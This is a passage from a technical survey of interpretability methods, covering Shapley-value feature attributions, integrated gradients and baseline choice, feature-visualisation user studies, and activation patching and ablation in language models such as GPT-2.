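Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, criticize both averages and call the choice between them a catch-22. Their argument against the marginal average uses a table with an added column that is the product of two others, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. For example, weekly pay is the hourly wage multiplied by the hours worked. If a tester keeps the wage and hours from one record but takes the pay from another, the three numbers almost never fit together. The model was not trained on such records, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation.

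They object to the conditional average mainly because its results depend on which columns the tester counts as features. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has a job ($A$) and no past default ($B$). $A$ and $B$ are independent, each is true of half the applicants, and the output is 1 for approval. For an approved applicant, $A$ and $B$ each have a conditional Shapley value of 3/8. Now suppose the table also has a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$.

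| | Job ($A$) | No default ($B$) | Copy of $B$ ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 3/8 | 3/8 | – |
| With the copy | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The bank's decisions are the same, but the job now counts for more than the default record, even if we add the record's two shares together (1/3). Two auditors who treated column $C$ differently would report different results for the same model. The marginal average avoids this if the model does not use the copy.

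The conditional average is also hard to compute because each subset of known features needs its own distribution, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Frye and colleagues propose estimating it with either a generative model that fills in missing entries or a network trained on incomplete records to predict the original model's output. The second method is much like EVAL-X when the original model is a classifier, and it was the more accurate of the two on all four datasets. On the drug data its mean squared error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for the marginal average and a best possible 0.0436. But testers have to train a new network for every model they explain, and the network's errors become part of the explanation.

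Kumar and colleagues add a criticism that applies to either average. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each have an average of zero. Knowing only one or two of them leaves the expected output at zero, so the Shapley method gives each feature exactly a third of the result, even if the values are 10, 1 and 1. Better estimates cannot fix this, because it follows from Shapley's formula.

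In 2020, Chen and colleagues proposed that testers choose between the marginal and conditional averages according to their purpose. As Rozenfeld summarises their view, the marginal average is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to explain the model, while the conditional average is "true to the data" and suits someone exploring relationships in the data. This is sensible advice for an engineer checking code or a biologist looking for patterns, but it doesn't tell the refused applicant which average to use, because the applicant wants to know how the bank's model treats real people. Marginal values may depend on applicants who could not exist, and conditional values may attribute the refusal to a column that the model does not use.

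### Keeping only realistic results

Minorics and Blöbaum, who had defended the marginal average with Janzing, later proposed a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but ignore its unrealistic results. Their method, ManifoldShap, defines

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}]$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of realistic records. The tester fixes the known entries, fills in the others from the whole table as for the marginal average, and discards the records outside $\mathcal{Z}$. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic records decides which to keep.

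Taufiq and colleagues prefer this to Yeh and colleagues' earlier proposal, which multiplies the model's output by the probability density of each record. In their counterexample, the two features are independent and normally distributed, and the model is $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so $x_1$ receives no attribution even though it is the only feature the model uses.

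ManifoldShap prevents impossible records from affecting an explanation, provided that the classifier detects them. But it does not solve the homeowner example, where only two kinds of record are realistic. If the tester sets $x_2$ to 1, the only realistic record also has $x_1 = 1$, so the unused feature still gets 1/4, as it does with the conditional average.

The two methods differ when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose the inputs disagree in 10 per cent of records and the tester counts all four combinations as realistic. ManifoldShap discards nothing and gives the unused feature 0, while the conditional average gives it 0.2. If the inputs disagree in one record in a thousand, ManifoldShap gives 0 when $\mathcal{Z}$ includes those rare records and 1/4 when it does not. The explanation can therefore depend on whether the tester counts rare combinations as realistic.

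### Reporting the choice

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the definition of $v(S)$ is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and that users rarely see such choices. It proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers know the assumptions behind the scores. It also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

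A useful report on tabular data would state which average the tester used, which records supplied the replacement values, and how the tester treated columns that nearly duplicate each other. If resources allow, testers could also compute both averages. If the two are close for a particular applicant, the choice matters little. If they differ widely, as they do for the homeowner, the report should name the correlated columns and give their combined contribution. In the homeowner example, that contribution is 1/2 for all four models under either average.

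## Interpolated inputs and synthesised images

Shapley values are impractical for photographs because even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which a tester could reveal in far too many possible orders to try. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, one of the methods in the ROAR experiments. It is much faster, usually needing between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. They also suspected that Shapley methods give misleading scores because they run the network on mixtures of a real input and a blank one, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

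In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", Sundararajan, Taly and Yan distrusted deletion tests because every experiment they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the data from faults in the network or the attribution method. They instead looked for a method that satisfies axioms, or conditions that any good attribution should meet, and proposed integrated gradients. But integrated gradients also runs the network on altered images, and its scores depend on how the network responds to them.

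### From a black image to a photograph

The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The tester moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, which makes a photograph gradually emerge from black. At each step the tester computes the gradient for every pixel. The score for feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

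where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, the tester replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps.

A gradient computed only at the photograph can miss an important feature. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no importance. Integrated gradients includes the slope between 0 and 1 and gives $x$ a score of 1.

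These are the main axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. A feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
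- Symmetry: if two features are interchangeable and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) discusses the further condition that scores should not change when an engineer converts a model's temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

Scores computed along any other fixed path from the baseline to the input would still satisfy the first four axioms. The straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry. But Janzing and colleagues point out that an average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can preserve symmetry too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that each proof in favour of integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions. None of the axioms refers to the training data.

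### Two pixels and the greys between them

A small example shows why that matters. Suppose every real image has two pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), and a network should output 1 only if both are white. Two functions that do this are

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + 3(x_1 - x_2)\,x_1(1 - x_1)$$

The extra term in $g$ is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the functions agree on all four real images. To explain the all-white image from a black baseline, the tester runs each function on uniformly grey images, $(\alpha, \alpha)$.

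| | $f$: left and right pixel | $g$: left and right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients halfway along the path | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 and −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values, same baseline | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The two functions give the same output, $\alpha^2$, even on the grey images. Their gradients differ because a gradient depends on how the output would change if one pixel became slightly lighter than the other. The two functions have the same Shapley values here because Shapley values use only the four real images, although with photographs they would also require unrealistic mixtures.

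The different scores correctly describe two fixed functions, but the difference does not reflect anything a network learned from real images, because no training image contained grey. Implementation invariance does not require the scores to match, since it applies only to networks that agree on every possible input.

The baseline also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3). $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path from a baseline of (0, 0), so it gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

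Now move the baseline to (2, 0), where the output is also 0. This time $x_2$ is the smaller number for the first half of the path and $x_1$ for the second half. The scores are

$$\text{IG}_1 = (1 - 2) \times \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = (3 - 0) \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$$

The feature that had all the credit now has a negative score, although the function and the input have not changed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's output is close to zero, but that check would not have revealed a problem with either baseline.

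### What the baseline hides

How unnatural the intermediate inputs look depends on the baseline. Blending a photograph with black gives a darker photograph, which a camera could have taken if the blend is not too dark. Blending it with another photograph gives a double exposure. For text, the tester blends word vectors, and the point halfway between zero and the vector for "cold" usually corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a text made of zero vectors is not a valid input, but they use it as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

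Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) observe in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that each baseline makes its own assumptions about what counts as a missing feature. A black baseline treats black as missing. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, a black pixel then always scores zero, so a crow's feathers get almost no credit even if the network recognises crows by them. The table lists the main alternatives and drawbacks that Shih and colleagues describe.

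| Baseline | Images along the path | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | The photograph fading into that colour | Hides features close to that colour |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | The photograph gradually sharpening | Favours fine detail |
| Many training images, with the scores averaged | Double exposures with unrelated pictures | The average often resembles a single colour |
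| Nearest training image from another class | Double exposures with one picture | Even the nearest picture is often very different |
| Generated image from another class | Blends of two similar pictures | Depends on the generator |

Shih and colleagues proposed the last of these to explain why a classifier chose one class instead of another. A classifier may call a fruit an apple partly because it is round, but roundness does not explain why it rejected "orange". With a black baseline, subtracting the scores for "orange" from those for "apple" does not solve this, because the confidence in "orange" probably stays near zero along the whole path.

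They therefore train a generator to turn the apple into the nearest realistic picture that the classifier would call an orange. For a target class $t$, it looks for an image $\tilde x$ that minimises

$$\|x - \tilde x\| - \log R(\tilde x) - \log S_t(\tilde x)$$

where $R$ is the probability that the image is realistic and $S_t$ is the classifier's confidence in the target class. The two pictures should share the round shape, which leaves the colour to explain the difference.

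Shih and colleagues criticise an earlier method for filling masked regions because its maps may reflect the generator more than the classifier. They reduce this risk by including the classifier in the generator's training. When they left it out, their maps failed a check that randomises the classifier's parameters to see whether the explanation changes. But the risk remains, because if the generator adds a leaf to every orange, the leaf may appear in the explanation. The images along the path can also be unrealistic, since a straight line between an image of an apple and one of an orange passes through a blend of the two.

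### Paths that bend

Testers can also keep the baseline and change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaces the straight-line path, which changes all the pixels together, with one that reveals the least important pixels first. In one example, a picture of a flower pot, this made the scores outside the pot less noisy. Another approach starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. A tester could also follow a path through images that a generative model can produce, so that each step looks realistic.

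A cleaner map is not strong evidence of a more faithful one. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against judging attributions by how much importance falls on the object, because the background can also contribute to a prediction. In their example of a cabbage butterfly, some of the importance fell on the leaf. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), a recent proposal for replacing the straight line, evaluates its attributions with standard faithfulness metrics. Most of these metrics remove features from the input, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs that the new path was meant to reduce.

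The best evidence for the original method is a case where its scores led researchers to a fault in a network that they could check independently. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a chosen target, such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The straight path was good enough to reveal this fault, but that is little evidence of its accuracy on photographs.

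According to the 2025 paper, any path keeps completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, but changing the path may lose symmetry. In the two-pixel example with $f = x_1 x_2$, suppose the tester turns the left pixel white before changing the right one. The output stays at 0 while the left pixel changes and rises to 1 while the right one does, so the right pixel gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the left pixel.

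If the path depends on the network, linearity can fail too, because the sum of two networks may produce a path that neither would produce alone. An adaptive path may also avoid images that the network reacts to strongly, so the explanation omits that reaction. This suits a doctor interested only in real scans, but not an auditor who needs to know how the network behaves on any input. If the path comes from a generative model, two auditors using different generative models can get different scores for the same network.

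### Images built to excite a unit

Integrated gradients ends at a real photograph, whereas feature visualisation usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a unit of the network responds strongly. A unit may be a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture. The resulting image is supposed to show what the unit detects in general, while an attribution explains the output for one input.

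*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives the main argument for using synthetic images instead of collecting the photographs that excite a unit most. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show the rest of the face too, so they may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eye or to the face. An image optimised to excite the unit need only contain what causes the response.

Unconstrained optimisation produces a noisy picture that activates the unit but looks meaningless to people. Olah and colleagues relate such pictures to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give wrong outputs. To avoid noisy pictures, researchers penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or require the image to keep activating the unit when the image is shifted or rotated slightly. They can also use a generative model to keep the image realistic.

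These constraints weaken the argument for synthetic images. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic but increase the risk of misleading correlations. With a generative model, it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from that model and which from the network. If the generative model has learned that eyes belong in faces, it may add a face to a picture for a unit that responds only to eyes.

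### Can people use the pictures?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people predict the responses of units in Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Participants saw reference images for a unit, some of which excited it strongly and some very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

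In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people without any reference images did little better. With photographs, participants were also more confident and, when they were right, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. Photographs were also better when people saw only one reference image, and when the researchers chose units known for their clear synthetic images. Experts did no better than other participants.

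The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units respond to natural inputs. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict those responses, but the experiment does not test whether synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Suppose a unit responds to aeroplane wings and all its reference photographs also show blue sky. A participant who wrongly thinks the unit detects sky will still choose the right photograph most of the time.

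Several of the same researchers addressed this in a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021). They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Someone who mistakes a wing detector for a sky detector should often fail this test.

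The researchers recruited 323 people online and tested 18 units of the same network. People shown synthetic images were right about 67 per cent of the time. The result was 66 or 67 per cent with photographs, blurred photographs with one sharp region, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. People with no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time. A simple rule, choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied part of the picture, was right 63 per cent of the time.

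Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even on the task designed to show their advantage. Covering part of a photograph also makes it an unusual input, so Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely classes before and after covering. The two sets overlapped for 97.8 per cent of the images, so it is unlikely that the patches simply confused the network. A more serious limitation is that each patch was 40 per cent as wide as the picture, which in many photographs is too large to cover an eye without also covering the face around it.

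In the same study, they repeated the earlier comparison online with some of the original units, and photographs again worked better than synthetic images. The finding has held up outside the laboratory, but largely the same team ran the replication, using the same network. Both studies also measure what people can learn from the pictures, and a picture could contain accurate information that people miss.

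### Different routes through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the network without human participants. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite many of the same units as photographs of cats do. They made synthetic images for the final layer of an ordinary Inception V1, where each unit corresponds to a known class, and ran them through the network.

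At each layer, they measured the correlation between the units' responses to synthetic images and to photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, which means a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third of the layers.

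The argument for synthetic images predicts some of this difference. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, and an image that isolated the wings would lack it, so its correlation with the photographs should be lower. But the image should still excite units that respond to parts of aeroplanes, and Geirhos and colleagues found very little similarity even in the middle layers, where such units are supposed to be. This is good evidence that these synthetic images activate the final unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. But the result covers only final-layer units in one network and one way of making the images, so it does not show that every synthetic image has this fault.

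They also showed that someone with access to a network can exploit the difference. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic image shows a doughnut. An added circuit classifies the input as a photograph or a synthetic image, then passes on the signal from a feather unit for photographs or a doughnut unit for synthetic images. They used such circuits to give every unit in the final layer the synthetic image of a different unit, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. An auditor who relied on the synthetic images would be badly misled about how the network handles photographs.

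Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit. Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and how strong those responses are. Without further assumptions about the network, in the worst case we can predict the unit's response to any other input no better than by guessing the midpoint. A few photographs would not determine an arbitrary function either, so the theorem is a reason not to rely on extreme examples alone, whether synthetic or natural.

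These results reduce synthetic images to a source of guesses to check against real data. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always together with photographs. Olah and colleagues had already done this with a unit whose synthetic image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. They generated several deliberately different images for the unit, and some had no eyes, which suggested that it responded mostly to the texture of fur. They then searched the dataset for photographs that activated the unit and found one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

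## Replacing activations inside a network

Photographs and synthetic images can suggest what a unit detects, but not how the rest of the network uses the unit's signal. Researchers test this by changing the signal while the network runs and observing the output. Replacing some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, during a run is called activation patching.

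During training, the later layers only received activations that the earlier layers had produced. An altered activation can therefore be unlike any they received in training, even when the input is an ordinary sentence, so the dispute about masked inputs also applies to altered activations.

### Three runs of the model

Most patching experiments use transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP add their results to a running total for each position, called the residual stream.

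Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the value stored in step 1.

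If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably carries information about where the landmark is. Repeating step 3 for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The effect of a patch is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

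In a made-up example where LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the probability of the right answer, because a probability cannot fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A harmful component could barely lower it further, and the test missed an attention head that earlier work had found to be harmful.

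### What to put in a component's place

Researchers often want to know how much a component matters, whatever information it carries. To find out, they try to delete it, which is called ablation. The rest of the network still needs some value in place of the component's output.

| Replacement value | Reason for using it | What can look unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple, and needs no data | Zero itself, if the component is never near zero |
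| Mean over many inputs | Avoids extreme values | The mean, if no single input produces it |
| Value after adding random noise to key words | Works on almost any prompt | The noise |
| Value from another real input, chosen at random | Every value is natural | Its combination with the other activations |
| Value from a closely matched prompt | Most of the context still fits | The combination, though usually less so |
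| Optimised constant | Does the least damage of any constant | The constant, if no input produces it |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement for an activation. If a neuron's activation lies between 5 and 7 on every real input, zero is an extreme value. Using the mean has a similar problem when a neuron is at 0 for half the inputs and at 10 for the rest, because its mean of 5 never occurs.

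In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information that the component carried about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Suppose a head passes on the name "Mary" and a researcher replaces its activation with one from a sentence about Tom. Later layers lose "Mary", but they also receive "Tom", which may conflict with the other information they have about the sentence. The mask token in the soup review also did both kinds of damage.

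To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[L\big(f_a(X),\, f(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $f_a$ is the model with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far its output differs from that of the original model $f$. Fixing the component at any constant removes all its information about the particular input. If zero raises $L$ more than $a^*$ does, the extra increase can't come from lost information, so Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing.

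They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using the indirect object identification task. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". For the median component, inserting the optimal constant did only 11.1 per cent as much damage as inserting zero, 17.7 per cent as much as random resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as inserting the mean. By their argument, spoofing causes most of the damage from the other three methods. Resampling did badly even though every value it inserts is natural, presumably because those values carry specific information about the wrong sentence.

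Li and Janson chose the optimal constant $a^*$ to do the least damage, so its ranking of components is more informative than the damage it does. That ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Matched prompts are the best of the earlier measures, but they don't provide a ground-truth ranking. The definition of $a^*$ also doesn't require it to be near natural activations, and Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain. If most prompts in a test had the same answer, the constant could supply that answer and make an important component look unnecessary.

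### Noise or a matched prompt

Activation patching involves a similar choice about how to corrupt the prompt. Meng and colleagues studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and their results pointed to the MLPs in the early and middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with matched prompts instead of noise, the clear peak around layer 16 hardly stood out. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts.

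Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. To check, they examined GPT-2 small's name movers, which are heads that attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. On 500 ordinary sentences about John and Mary, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads behaved normally with the two names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other.

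The split attention is weak evidence of disruption. Without information about which name occurs twice, the heads should split their attention between the two, so they may have been working properly. A second experiment gives stronger evidence by testing another group of heads, which suppress the repeated name and which the name movers depend on. Restoring that group's clean activations recovered the full effect with matched prompts (1.04 on the scale above) but less than half of it with noise (0.49), so something besides the missing name must have interfered.

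Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, the peaks were sharper with matched prompts than with noise. They recommend matched prompts where possible, but not every sentence can be paired with another of the same length that differs only in the relevant word. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters.

Chan and colleagues extended the use of real activations in 2022 with causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about how a network works by resampling activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. In that case, the network should perform about as well as before. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) report in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching between prompts tends to push a model less far out of distribution than ablation does.

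Some later researchers describe causal scrubbing as a method that keeps a network's internal states within their usual distribution, while others say it deliberately moves them outside it. Both descriptions can be right, because each inserted activation comes from a real input, but the combination may not occur on any real input.

### Two natural states can make an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. They use "divergence" to mean an altered state's departure from the states that natural inputs produce.

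Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and the natural states for one class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two states on the edge of the disc, $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$. A patch that keeps the first number of one and the second number of the other gives $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

so the new state lies well outside the disc, although both its numbers are common. The nine-year-old with 20 years of employment is the same kind of error.

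The same problem arises for regions other than discs. Grant and colleagues show that a region is safe from such patches only if it contains every possible combination of its coordinates' values. Among convex regions, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

The theorem guarantees that some pairs of states will produce an unnatural mixture, but not that most will. If natural states were spread evenly over the disc, a patch between two random ones would produce a state outside it only about 9 per cent of the time. The frequency in a real network depends on the shape of its natural region, which nobody knows exactly. The proof also does not show whether later layers respond differently outside the region.

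### Learned directions and dormant pathways

A whole component usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers also patch a single direction within its state. Write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the states on two prompts and $v$ for a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

which copies the position along $v$ from A and leaves everything else as it was in B.

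Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and colleagues, learns which directions to patch. A researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The hypothesis predicts what the model should output if only that fact changed. Training then adjusts the directions, but not the model, so that patching produces those outputs as often as possible. The success rate on new examples is called interchange intervention accuracy. The usual training objective rewards the right output regardless of which path through the network produces it.

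Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how that can mislead. Imagine a state of two numbers. The first is 1 for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and −1 for "The Colosseum is in", but no later layer reads it. The second could change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but it is 0 for both prompts. Patching the whole state turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, and the answer stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

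$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value neither prompt produces, and the answer changes. The patch has combined a disconnected direction, which tracks the landmark but has no effect on the answer, with a dormant direction that affects the answer but does not track the landmark. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model normally stores the location along the diagonal.

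Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had considered unimportant for the task. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. In the residual stream, however, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, and they supported this with further experiments on the heads that write and read it.

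They acknowledge that the same result could also be described as the patch disturbing only one of two active signals that normally cancel in the layer. The small example fits this description too, since changing the state along the other diagonal would push the answer back by the same amount. They think real cancellation is unlikely to be the usual explanation, because it would have to occur in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

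Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They also disputed how common the problem is in practice. The arithmetic still shows that a successful patch can use a dormant pathway, but we can't estimate how often this happens from one case in a small model that was chosen to show the problem.

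Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, approach the problem through the training objective. They start by asking why a learned direction often changes the output more than the whole state that contains it. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, the diagonal contributes +1 and the other diagonal −1, so the whole state's effect is 0.

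DAS usually keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to select directions of this kind. In one example, a small Qwen model completes a film review with "great" or "terrible". Patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and most of the excess effect disappeared. They tested this just before the output in fourteen models.

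That is good evidence that a large learned effect can come from how the direction was trained rather than from the model's normal processing. It does not show that every inflated effect uses a dormant pathway, because the parts that counteract the effect may be active on real inputs. The addition rule is also only approximate for large changes. Patching the whole state involves no training, so it is a useful comparison for anyone who reports a learned direction.

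### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured divergence in three common methods, using language models from the Llama family with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first method is DAS, the learned version of patching. The second adds the difference between the average states of two groups of inputs to the state. The third replaces the state with one rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a state from a small number of features.

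For each method, Grant and colleagues calculated the earth mover's distance between altered and natural states, which is the average distance one set of points has to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the baseline distance between natural states and other natural states. The differences were also visible when they plotted the states in two dimensions. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because some divergence does not affect any claim a researcher wants to make.

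They call divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a change $u$ that the next layer's weights $W$ turn into zero:

$$W(h + u) = Wh + Wu = Wh$$

In another case, later layers use only the sign of a number. A patch may combine a value of 3 with other activations that normally accompany a value of 8, but the output is the same because both values are positive.

Pernicious divergence activates hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affect the output after the patch. Grant and colleagues build a network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero. Each class has two natural states. They patch the B states by adding the average A state minus the average B state.

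| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One natural A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The other natural A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both natural B states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One B state after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other B state after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, since the network now assigns both states to class A. One works entirely through unit 3, which no natural state activates, while the other works through unit 1, as natural A states do. A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell the two patches apart.

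A hidden pathway can also change the output in some contexts but not others. In an extended version of the example, activity in unit 3 lowers the threshold for a third class, C. The network then classifies the patched state as A in most contexts but as C in some, including contexts where it would classify no natural state as C. Testing every context is not feasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

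Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. An engineer who only wants to switch an answer from B to A may not care which unit causes the switch, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model normally recognises A, because unit 3 plays no part in that.

Their remedy changes how DAS is trained. For each patch, the researcher works out which facts the altered state should represent, collects natural states that represent those facts, and averages them. Write $\hat h$ for the altered state and $\bar h$ for this average. The additional penalty is

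$$\tfrac12\,\|\hat h - \bar h\|^2 \;-\; \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, \bar h)$$

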